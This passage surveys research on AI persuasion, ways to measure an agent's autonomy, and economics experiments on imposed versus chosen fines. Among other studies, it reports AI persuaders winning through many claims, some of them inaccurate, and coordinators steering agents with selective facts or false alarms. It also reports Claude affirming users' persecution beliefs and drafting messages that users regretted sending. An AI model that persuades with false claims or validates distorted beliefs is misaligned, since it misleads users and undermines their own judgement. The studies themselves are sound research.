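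AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was.

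Influence doesn't reduce autonomy just because it usually succeeds. A good proof in a geometry class convinces nearly every pupil, yet the pupils still govern their own beliefs. If they resisted the proof, we would think less of their judgement. On all four accounts of autonomy, the pupils lose none, but the formula behind the autonomy paradox would give them a lower autonomy score.

But if the pupils were competent at geometry, they would have rejected a bad proof. Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that people discriminated between claims in this way. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Some of the AI systems were far less accurate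 than the humans, so the experiments weren't a pure test of honest persuasion, but they do suggest that honest persuasion would have moved these people for much the same reasons as dishonest persuasion.

That is a serious weakness on the reasons-responsive account, though it isn't unique to AI. Few people can check a statistic about housing policy in the middle of a conversation, whoever cites it. It also matters why making more claims was so effective, which the researchers couldn't determine. Each claim may have added a little to the case, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the argument that a particular person cared about. In either case, people would have been responding to the content. But they may instead have taken a long list as a sign of a strong case, without assessing the claims. The researchers also suggest that long, fast messages may have left people less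 chance to think of objections.

A follow-up survey gives weak evidence against that last possibility. People usually lose opinions sooner if they formed them without much thought. In September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on those who answered had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect didn't fade any faster, since 14 per cent of it remained, compared with 5 per cent of the humans', but most of the change was gone in both groups. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. Influence that fades this much hasn't taken over anyone's values, though it may still have determined what they did that day.

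Persuasion by AI does fairly well on the publicity test. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But a label only tells people that AI generated the message. To pass the stronger test, the coordinator would also have to disclose how it chose its claims and what it left out.

A persuader can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to leave out. Suppose three of an agent's ten neighbours reciprocate. A coordinator that wants cooperation can describe only those three, and one that wants defection can describe only the other seven. If the agent can't check, and each coordinator nearly always succeeds, the agent's choice depends on which coordinator reaches it first rather than on how its neighbours behave. On Raz's account the agent has lost its independence. It also no longer responds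 to the reasons that bear on its choice, even though everything it heard was true. An equally persuasive coordinator would leave the agent's autonomy intact if it succeeded only when the evidence as a whole supported its advice.

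## Ways to measure whether an agent still decides for itself

Researchers in robotics, artificial life and machine learning have proposed several ways to measure how far an agent decides for itself. The coordinator example suggests a simple test. Suppose true evidence and a false alarm would each raise the agent's chance of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.9. A good measure of autonomy retention should give a lower score after the false alarm. De Curtò and de Zarzà's formulas, which use exposure and persuasion, give the same score in both cases, and so do most of the alternatives.

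### Who makes the decision

The easiest measure is to record who makes each decision. *Tool-RoCo* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this to rank teams of robots on four levels of autonomy in tasks such as packing groceries. At the lowest level, one language model chooses every robot's actions. At the second, it also chooses which robots to activate. At the third, each robot has its own model and chooses for itself. At the highest, a single robot starts active and decides whether to bring in others, which can then do the same.

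Zhang and colleagues treat calling on another robot as one more tool that a robot can use, and they calculate two ratios from the record of tool calls:

cooperative tool ratio = calls that activate or release other robots ÷ all tool calls

self-organisation ratio = calls that activate other robots ÷ calls that activate or release them

Across four language models, the cooperative tool ratio averaged 7.09 per cent and the self-organisation ratio 96.42 per cent, so the robots seldom asked each other for help and almost never released a helper. Neither ratio clearly indicates autonomy. A robot that kept asking for help it didn't need would have a higher cooperative tool ratio than one that finished the job alone. Zhang and colleagues interpret the high self-organisation ratio partly as a failing, because the robots kept helpers they no longer needed.

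A record of who made each decision also leaves out how others influenced it. The coordinator's agent chooses its own move under all six methods, so it would have the same rank whether the coordinator informed it, lied to it or threatened it. Vote shares leave out influence too. In Hsing and colleagues' experiment, the seed agent's team cooperated far more often when the agent could argue, although it had one vote in five either way.

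### Dependence on the agent's own past

Another approach measures how well an agent's own past predicts what it does next. It uses mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is often expressed in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

*Autonomy* (2008), a paper in the journal *BioSystems*, proposes to measure autonomy by

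*I*(*S*ₜ₊₁ ; *S*ₜ | *E*ₜ, *E*ₜ₋₁, …),

where *S*ₜ is the agent's state at time *t* and *E*ₜ is the state of its environment. This is how much the agent's present state reveals about its next one to an observer who already knows what the environment has done. Calculating it takes a long record of both. If the environment fully determines what the agent does, the score is zero.

Suppose an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner who cooperates at random half the time. If we treat the agent's latest move as its state and don't know how it started, the scores are as follows.

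| What the agent does | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| Copies the partner's last move | 0 |
| Tosses a coin every round | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 0 |
| Repeats its own last move 90 per cent of the time | 0.53 |
| Alternates between cooperating and defecting | 1 |

The coin-tosser's score of zero makes sense, since acting at random isn't governing oneself. But an agent that always cooperates out of firm conviction also gets zero, because its next move is already certain and knowing its past can't make it more predictable. The agent that mechanically alternates gets the highest score. These results fit *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a report on the same measure that found a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

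The measure works poorly for agents that reason from evidence. Suppose an agent's state consists only of the conclusions it has drawn, by fixed rules, from everything its neighbours have done. An observer who knew all the neighbours' moves could work out those conclusions, so the agent's state would add no information and the score would be zero. The score would also be zero if the agent applied the same rules to a series of false alarms.

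The 2008 paper notes that the formula works well only if the agent can't influence its environment. If the agent fully controls the environment, the paper recommends ignoring the environment's history and using *I*(*S*ₜ₊₁ ; *S*ₜ) instead. If the agent and environment influence each other, it is unclear which of them produced a correlation. A "causal" version of the measure can settle this, but only if we already know how the two interact.

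Even that version is unreliable when the agent and the environment produce an effect jointly. Suppose an agent keeps its last move if the partner cooperates and switches if the partner defects. Against the random partner, neither player's last move alone predicts the agent's next one, but the two together determine it. The original formula gives this agent a full bit of autonomy, although its moves depend just as much on the partner.

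The paper tries out its measures on simple automata, including "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. Gliders have no values to govern themselves by, so this is a different idea of autonomy from the philosophical one. In *Autonomy*, an editorial for the same issue of the journal, Boden (2008) warned readers not to expect all the issue's clarifications of the concept to be consistent.

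### Changes in the probability of a choice

A more direct approach is to compare what an agent does with what it would have done if someone else had acted differently. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this comparison to reward artificial agents for influencing each other. If *p*(*a* | *m*) is the chance that an agent takes action *a* after message *m*, the influence of the message is

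*D* = Σ *p*(*a* | *m*) ln [*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)],

where the sum covers all the actions the agent could take. Here *p*(*a*) is the agent's average chance of taking the action, over all the messages the sender might have sent, weighted by how often it sends them. The formula is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability 0.9 after a message and 0.5 without one, and the coordinator sends a message in half the rounds. The agent's average chance of cooperating is then 0.7, and its average chance of defecting is 0.3. The influence of a message is

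*D* = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.226 − 0.110 ≈ 0.12 nats.

A nat is about 1.44 bits. In rounds without a message, the same calculation gives about 0.09 nats, because the agent's behavior in those rounds also differs from its average behavior. The mean of the two values, about 0.10 nats, is the mutual information between the coordinator's choice to send a message and the agent's move.

The calculated influence doesn't depend on whether the message is true. A false alarm that raises the agent's chance of cooperating to 0.9 has the same influence, 0.12 nats, as true evidence that does so. Influence doesn't depend on the direction of the change either, so a message that lowered the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 would also have an influence of 0.12 nats.

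The result also depends on how often the coordinator sends the message, even if the agent always responds in the same way.

| Share of rounds with a message | Agent's average chance of cooperating | Influence of a message in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.007 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 |

A coordinator that repeats its message in every round has no influence by this measure, because the agent's average behaviour already includes the effect of the message and there is nothing to compare it with. The measure is therefore poor at detecting constant pressure. Comparing the agent's behaviour with what it does when the coordinator is silent gives 0.37 nats however often the message is sent, but this requires finding out what the agent does in silence.

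That is a general problem with this approach, because it requires the probabilities of actions in situations that didn't happen. Jaques and colleagues first got these probabilities from the other agents' neural networks. Later they trained each agent to predict what the others would do, so it only needed to observe them.

The agents played two games in which they gathered apples from a limited supply. In both, groups gathered more when some or all members earned a reward for influencing others. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a second agent could tell from this movement that there was an apple outside its own view.

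When the agents could also send messages, the agents most influenced by them tended to earn the most. Across 100 variations of each game's settings, the correlation was 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. Jaques and colleagues plausibly suggest that, because listeners learned to act only for their own reward and could ignore any message, a sender could keep influencing them only by being useful. Such influence counts in favour of the sender, whereas in de Curtò and de Zarzà's first formula any influence lowers autonomy.

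But Jaques and colleagues note that this may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly. A sender that lied would gradually lose its influence, but in a single encounter lying might benefit it, as it might for a coordinator that needs a false alarm to work only once.

### The options an agent still has

Some measures ignore the choice an agent makes and consider what it could have done. Klyubin and colleagues introduced one of these in 2005 under the name "empowerment". It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what the agent later observes:

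empowerment = max *I*(*A* ; *S*′),

where *A* is the agent's action, *S*′ is what it observes afterwards, and the maximum covers every way of choosing among its actions. An agent has high empowerment if its actions reliably lead to different results. The calculation requires a model of what each action would lead to, but no record of what the agent chose.

Empowerment detects force well, as an example from the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose the agent observes only its score. It gets 3 or 0 if it cooperates and 5 or 1 if it defects, so the score always shows which move it made, and its empowerment over one round is 1 bit. If the coordinator secretly turned half the agent's attempts to defect into cooperation, and the other player always cooperated, the agent's empowerment would fall to about 0.32 bits.

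Empowerment is a worse measure for threats. Under a fine of 3 for defecting, the agent scores 3 or 0 if it cooperates and 2 or −2 if it defects, so its move can still be inferred from its score and empowerment remains 1 bit. Against a player who always cooperates, a fine of exactly 2 would lower empowerment to zero, because both moves would then score 3. Raising the fine to 3 would restore the full bit, even though the agent would be worse off. True evidence and false alarms don't change the outcomes of the moves, so neither affects empowerment.

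Researchers have extended empowerment to settings with several agents. Jaques and colleagues report that Guckelsberger and colleagues designed video game opponents that try to increase their own empowerment, reduce the player's, and increase the effect of their own actions on the player's future. An opponent given the last goal tended to stay close to the player.

A cruder test is whether an influence changes an agent's payoffs. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2024), a governing program learns which information to show 20 language-model agents to maximise their total score. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, with the same payoffs as in the coordinator example. Chen and colleagues say this preserves the agents' autonomy because the program changes only how much they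 know about past behaviour. They contrast it with top-down interventions such as rearranging the network.

The program usually chose one of three kinds of information to show an agent: only its own and its partner's last moves, those moves plus both players' overall cooperation rates, or those moves plus the cooperation rates of the agent and its neighbours. The table compares the results, averaged over ten runs, with those from showing every agent the same kind of information throughout.

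| What the agents saw | Average cooperation | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the program chose | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves, own rate and neighbours' rates | 76% | 88% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves, own rate and partner's rate | 11% | 4% |

The agents cooperated least when they always knew their partner's record. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer memory makes agents less forgiving. A program meant to increase cooperation would therefore do better to withhold the record from any agent that would defect because of it, even though the record is directly relevant to that agent's choice.

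The program could strongly influence the agents without lying. After both players had defected, an agent that saw only the last moves cooperated 49 per cent of the time. It always cooperated if it also learned that it and its neighbours had often cooperated, and never did if it learned that they had rarely cooperated. The program can steer an agent by choosing which facts to show it, much as the coordinator could by describing only some of the agent's neighbours. A test based only on payoffs would show no loss of autonomy from this selection or from a false alarm, since lies don't change payoffs either.

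### Measures for AI assistants and the people who use them

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting. It tests six ways AI assistants can support that capacity and gives the following average scores for 25 models.

| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
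| Avoid value manipulation | Help the user act on an odd value, such as a preference for palindromes, even if it costs money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Decline to decide, say, whether the user should quit a job | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
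| Maintain social boundaries | Turn down a role such as boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

One language model wrote the users' messages, 500 for each behaviour, and another marked the replies by deducting points from ten. For example, an assistant that gives a student the full answer loses seven points. To check the marking, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 replies. The marking model agreed moderately well with the average human mark, scoring 0.583 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people agreed less well with the average of the others, scoring 0.320.

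A model can score well on one of the six behaviours and badly on another. Anthropic's models had the best scores overall but the worst for avoiding value manipulation. Models from xAI were the best at correcting misinformation and the worst at deferring decisions. An average would hide these differences. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to try to maximise the scores.

Some of the scoring is also philosophically disputable. When a user under stress asks the assistant to make an important decision, an assistant that agrees loses points. Raz would accept that people can have good reason to let someone else decide, at least in some matters, and refusing may frustrate a choice the user made autonomously. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that current models aren't reliable enough for such decisions, but that is a reason to doubt the assistant's competence more than the user's autonomy.

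One of the six behaviours concerns truth and tests whether an assistant corrects a user's mistaken belief, but the benchmark doesn't measure how users respond to false claims the assistant makes. Because the users are simulated and each test covers only one reply, the scores describe the assistants and can't show whether anyone kept control of their choices.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

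In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might disempower her in three different ways. It might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her without her noticing into ranking economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

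Unlike the formulas above, this definition distinguishes true evidence from a false alarm, because only the false alarm leaves the agent with a false belief. It seems less suited to threats. Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation if she understands it and acts on her values. An agent that correctly believes it will lose 3 points for defecting, and cooperates because it values points, hasn't lost anything by this definition.

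Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe most users' values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who regularly asks the assistant whether she is a good person creates a moderate potential for distorted value judgements. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a weak test, because a model that graded everything "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe".

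The conversations took place in one week of December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each kind appeared in at least one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. The rates were higher for users who were vulnerable or treated the assistant as an authority.

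In many cases the users sought the influence themselves. Some asked whether they were right to think others were persecuting them, and the assistant emphatically said yes. Others asked for messages to send to a partner and appeared to send them word for word.

The study also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred. It found that users had adopted a distorted belief in about 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in about 0.018 per cent. Some of the users who acted against their values had sent messages that the assistant wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". It found no such signs of distorted value judgements.

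These figures probably miss many cases, as the researchers say. They studied each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it before the conversation ended. Regret is also an imperfect sign, because people sometimes regret choices that were entirely their own. And a model that reads only a transcript often can't check whether a user's colleagues are plotting against her. It can judge whether the assistant had good grounds for agreeing, but a badly supported claim may still be true.

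Psychologists often measure autonomy by asking people how far they feel they choose what they do. Users' ratings of their conversations with Claude suggest that such answers can mislead. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs, presumably because the users hadn't noticed. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got far fewer positive ratings, but these users had evidently noticed, since they often expressed regret.

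In the same sample, potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't establish why. The assistant may have changed, different kinds of users may have chosen to rate it, or users' willingness to confide in it may have changed.

### Comparing responses to true and false messages

A sound measure would need to compare how an agent responds to true and false messages of equal force. Equal force can't mean equal effect, because then the comparison could never find a difference. De Curtò and colleagues' second study doesn't allow a clean comparison, because its honest and manipulative messages also had different labels.

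The simplest solution is to keep the message the same and change the facts. The coordinator could tell an agent that its neighbour copies its last move, sometimes when this is true and sometimes when it isn't. The agent could look up some of the neighbour's past moves before choosing. If it then responded differently when the message was true than when it was false, the cause would have to be what it found. Four imaginary agents show what the test might reveal.

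| Agent | Chance of cooperating without a message | After a true message | After a false message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Credulous | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unmoved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contrary | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the coordinator sends a true message in half the rounds and is otherwise silent, the message has an influence of 0.12 nats on every agent except the unmoved one. Only the discerning agent responds differently to true and false messages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally, which makes them more like the credulous agent.

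The difference between the last two columns is zero for both the unmoved agent and the credulous one, so it isn't enough on its own. The coordinator has no control over the unmoved agent, although that agent may be bad at recognising reasons. We also need to know how far the false message moves each agent from what it would otherwise do.

A message with no relevant content would be a useful control. While preparing their prompts, Chen and colleagues found that their model always defected in the first round, but cooperated about half the time once they told it to consider the scenario and act as if it were taking part, even though this instruction gave it no evidence about the other player. If an agent responds no more to a true message than to an irrelevant one of the same length, it probably isn't responding to the evidence.

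The test also depends on what the agent can check. If it can't look up its neighbour's moves, it has to respond to true and false messages in the same way, however good its judgement is. Researchers could run the test with and without access to the neighbour's record. If the agent can tell true messages from false ones only when it has access, the difference shows how much control it loses when the coordinator withholds the record.

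An agent could do perfectly on this test, ignoring every bluff and cooperating whenever the coordinator can really collect a fine, and still be coerced. Detecting this also requires measuring the agent's options. The fine lowers the agent's best available score whether the other player cooperates or defects, and the payment raises it. Against a player who cooperates, the best score is 5 if the coordinator does nothing, 3 under the fine of 3, and 6 under the payment of 3. Against a player who defects, the best scores are 1, 0 and 3, respectively.

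This comparison gives the same result for a fine the coordinator imposes and an identical fine the agents voted for. An agent's share of the decision is useful here because the agent had a vote on one fine and no say in the other. Researchers could combine all these figures into one score, but they would need to decide how much each should count, and an experiment can't settle that.

The test is easier to run on language models than on people. Chen and colleagues could give a model the same prompt 100 times and count how often it cooperated. A person who has heard a false alarm can't return to the state she was in before, so researchers have to compare groups. Suppose a false message raises a group's rate of cooperation from 50 to 70 per cent. The same rise could occur if every member became somewhat more likely to cooperate, or if half were credulous and the other half discerning.

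## How people cooperate under imposed and chosen rules

People who cooperate because someone makes them might do less than people who choose to cooperate. They might also give up sooner once the pressure stops, or retaliate. Economists have tested these possibilities in games played for real money, mostly by students, and occasionally in everyday life.

Such experiments can show that autonomy helps cooperation last, but not that cooperation without it is illegitimate. Even if people cooperated just as much, and for just as long, under a dictator's fine as under one they had voted for, only the voters would have had a say. And if people do keep a chosen rule for longer, even a dictator who cared only about compliance would have a reason to let them choose.

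### A fine that people voted for

Farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules that they wrote themselves, but farmers who write their own rules may have been more cooperative to begin with. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of choosing a rule from existing differences between the people who choose it and those who don't.

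In the experiment, 276 students at Brown University played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, each round with a randomly chosen partner from their group. Two cooperators got 50 points each and two defectors got 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator got 10. Each group then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator 12 points. A computer randomly determined whether a group's votes counted and, if they didn't, whether the fine was imposed anyway. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether there would be a fine, but not how many people had voted for it. They then played ten more rounds.

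Unlike the coordinator's fine of 3, this fine doesn't make cooperating the better move whatever the other player does. A student who expects her partner to defect still gets 40 by defecting and only 10 by cooperating. If *p* is the chance that her partner will cooperate, cooperating pays only when

50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be above 30/32, or about 94 per cent. The fine therefore helps only students who trust each other a great deal.

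The table shows how many students cooperated in the first round after the vote, with the number of students in brackets.

| | Group's votes decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, student voted for it | 82% (55) | 58% (33) |
| Fine, student voted against it | 41% (17) | 42% (31) |
| No fine, student voted for one | 24% (25) | 24% (34) |
| No fine, student voted against one | 15% (55) | 4% (26) |

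Overall, 72 per cent of students cooperated under a fine their group had chosen, and 50 per cent under a fine the computer had imposed. This comparison is misleading because supporters of the fine cooperated more anyway, and they made up 76 per cent of the students under a chosen fine but 52 per cent of those under an imposed one. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared students who had voted the same way. The computer and the votes of the other members of a supporter's randomly formed group determined whether her fine was chosen or imposed, so this did not depend on how cooperative she was.

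Supporters of the fine cooperated 82 per cent of the time when their group had chosen it and 58 per cent when the computer had. Among opponents, who chose the fine made no difference at first. The gap among supporters does not seem to come from annoyance at a computer that ignored their votes, because when there was no fine, they cooperated equally often whether the group or the computer had decided against it.

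When groups decided for themselves, the fine raised cooperation by 55 percentage points. Most of this increase, about 35 points, came from the fine itself and would have occurred without anyone's consent. Another 15 points came from the group having chosen the fine, and about 4 from the larger share of supporters in groups that chose it. (The paper gives 36 instead of 35 and 14 instead of 15, but its formula gives the figures used here when applied to its cooperation rates.)

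A student whose group chose the fine could also work out that at least two of the four members wanted it, which might have made her trust them more. To test this, the researchers ran further sessions with 148 students and told them whether at least two or at most two members of their group had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine, supporters who knew that at least two members had voted for it cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time. This is still well below 82 per cent, so information about the votes seems to explain only about a fifth of the gap.

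The effect on supporters lasted all ten rounds and ranged from 20 to 32 percentage points, although in some rounds it was not statistically significant even at the 10 per cent level. Opponents of a chosen fine also began to cooperate more after a round or two, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated, but this effect had faded by the seventh round. Ten rounds took only a few minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about how long a chosen rule would last in a village or a firm.

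Later work supports the result but suggests it applies less widely. *The Democracy Effect* proposes removing the bias in another way, by weighting supporters and opponents by their share of all participants rather than their share of the groups that chose the fine. With these weights, 63 per cent of students cooperated in the first round under a chosen fine, compared with 50 per cent under an imposed one, so the effect of voting remains in the 2010 data. It didn't appear in a second experiment, in which people did real work and their earnings didn't depend on anyone else's effort.

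The difference between the two experiments suggests that voting works mainly by helping people rely on each other. If people worked harder because they had chosen the rules, the vote should have mattered in both experiments. A joint decision might make each member expect the others to keep to it, which would fit Gilbert's idea that an agreement commits the parties together. But the experiments differed in other ways, so this is only one plausible explanation.

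Forty-seven per cent of the students voted against the fine, even though the whole group stood to gain from it. Students with higher maths scores were more likely to vote for it. In a review of experiments on democratic institutions, Pedro Dal Bó reports a new experiment in which support for efficient rules also seemed to depend on how well people understood the situation. This complicates the argument that self-interested players would all consent to such a rule, because some may not see that it helps them.

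### Punishing each other

In many experiments the players punish each other directly. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, put 240 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute some to a common project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group received 1.6 in total while the contributor lost 0.6 overall. In some rounds the students could then pay one token to take three from another member. Students were in a new group each round and never met the same person twice, so punishers could not expect to benefit if the people they punished contributed more later.

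People punished anyway, mostly those who had contributed little. Roughly three-quarters of the students contributed 15 tokens or more in the last round with punishment, while roughly three-quarters contributed 5 or less in the last round without it. In the groups that began with punishment, contributions fell once it was removed. This suggests that much of the cooperation depended on the threat of punishment and hadn't become a habit.

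The results were different elsewhere. For *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. This time the groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. With punishment available, the average contribution ranged from 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to under 6 in Athens.

Much of the variation came from antisocial punishment, in which people punish someone who contributed at least as much as they did. It was rare in Boston and common in Athens and Muscat. Some of it looked like revenge, since people who had lost tokens in one round were often more willing to punish generous contributors in the next. It was also more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against things like tax evasion and fare dodging. People who see punishment as an attack rather than fair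 criticism of their behaviour may retaliate.

A meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange (2013) of 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies where people trust each other more. These societies probably need punishment least. It is hard to tell whether trust makes punishment more effective or whether good institutions produce both.

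Alsobay and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants, varying 14 features such as how long the game lasted and whether the players could communicate. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss. Fehr and Gächter's main finding, that punishment raises contributions, has therefore held up well. But contributors don't necessarily end up better off, because punishment reduces the earnings of both the person who punishes and the person punished.

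### Moving to groups with sanctions

If punishment is costly and unpleasant, people might leave groups that allow it. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 participants in seven groups of 12. In each of 30 rounds, people chose between an institution with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a project shared by everyone who had made the same choice. The project returned 1.6 times the total contributions to its members, as in Fehr and Gächter's game. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Under the sanctioning institution, people could spend these on other members, and each token spent either gave a member one token or took three away.

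At first only 37 per cent of people chose sanctions, and they earned less than those who didn't. By the last round 93 per cent had chosen sanctions. On average, this group contributed 19.3 tokens and earned 51.4, while those without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people, 144 in each of seven European cities. They decided in advance to count the result as replicated only if a large majority chose sanctions in the last round, and if those people contributed and earned significantly more than the rest. The results met every condition in five of the seven cities.

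The last column of the table below follows from the rules and isn't in the paper. Without punishment, members would earn an average of 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. Rewards only move tokens from one member to another, so any shortfall from that amount must come from punishment.

| Last round | Chose sanctions | Average contribution with sanctions | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without | Lost to punishment per member |
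|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 0.2 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 1.8 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 | 1.9 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 | 1.1 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 | 0.7 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 | 1.6 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 | 5.0 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 | 6.0 |

Oxford and Warsaw are the two that failed. People in Warsaw contributed more than people in Bologna but earned less, because they were still punishing each other heavily in the last round. Elsewhere, sanctions cost little by then because people contributed enough that others seldom punished them. Even a threat that is rarely carried out may be the only reason people contribute.

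The move to sanctions shows that people came to prefer living with them, given what they could earn elsewhere, but this may not mean that they accepted them. The choice became rather one-sided. In the last round of the original study, someone who disliked sanctions could leave only by giving up about 9 of 51 tokens and joining a group that contributed almost nothing. Henrich (2006), who discussed the experiment when it came out, describes how cooperation can spread when people copy those who are more successful or move to join them. People who move for this reason may be acting on good evidence about what pays, without any view on whether the punishments are fair.

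The experiment also didn't force anyone to live under sanctions, so it can't show whether people who choose them cooperate more than people who have no choice. The people who moved early may have been more cooperative to begin with. Lo Iacono and colleagues add that the prices of reward and punishment were rather arbitrary, and that the result may not extend to places with other cultural traditions. Herrmann and colleagues' results give good reason to take the second concern seriously.

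Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments but argues that anthropological and historical evidence doesn't support the claim that it sustains cooperation in real communities. He says institutions that develop on their own tend to use methods that require little sacrifice, and they ensure that enforcers don't lose by punishing others. The official in Törbel likewise gained from policing the pasture, because he kept half of each fine.

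### The cost of imposing a minimum

The person in charge can also limit what others may do. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, gave one player, the agent, 120 points and let him pass any number of them to another player, the principal. Each point he passed was worth two to her. Before he decided, she could leave the choice to him or require him to pass a minimum number. Each agent stated how many points he would pass in each case.

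On average, control did not benefit those who imposed it. It always would have if agents were purely selfish, because they would have given nothing if left alone and exactly the minimum if controlled.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given if she imposed it | Average given if she left the choice open |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

The minimum forced the least generous agents to give more. But many others gave less than they would have given freely, apparently because they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. A higher minimum reduced this loss because it left agents less room to cut back. Most principals seem to have expected the loss, since only about a quarter imposed the minimum of 5.

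Agents gave more when the experimenters set a minimum of 10 for everyone than when the principal chose to impose the same minimum. Their options were identical in both cases, so they must have been reacting to the principal's decision and not to the loss of options. Empowerment depends only on what an agent's actions can bring about, so it would not capture this difference.

The finding has held up only in part. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), and classes the result as mixed. They repeated the experiment four times and added an extension. They largely confirmed that some people give less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to outweigh what the principal gained by imposing a minimum.

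Hidden costs also depend on the kind of control. In a later version of the game, with informal agreements between the players, these costs disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. They also seem smaller when the minimum protects something the principal already owns. People appear to resent a restriction less when they can see a fair reason for it or when the person imposing it is bound too. This favors rules such as a fine that every player faces, and it fits less well with the idea that any loss of options produces resistance.

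### Late parents

For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks and counted the parents who collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, or about three dollars, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

Late collections rose at the six centres with fines and settled at roughly twice their former level. At the other four they hardly changed. The six centres abolished the fine after 12 weeks, but parents kept coming late about as often as they had under it for the remaining four weeks of the study.

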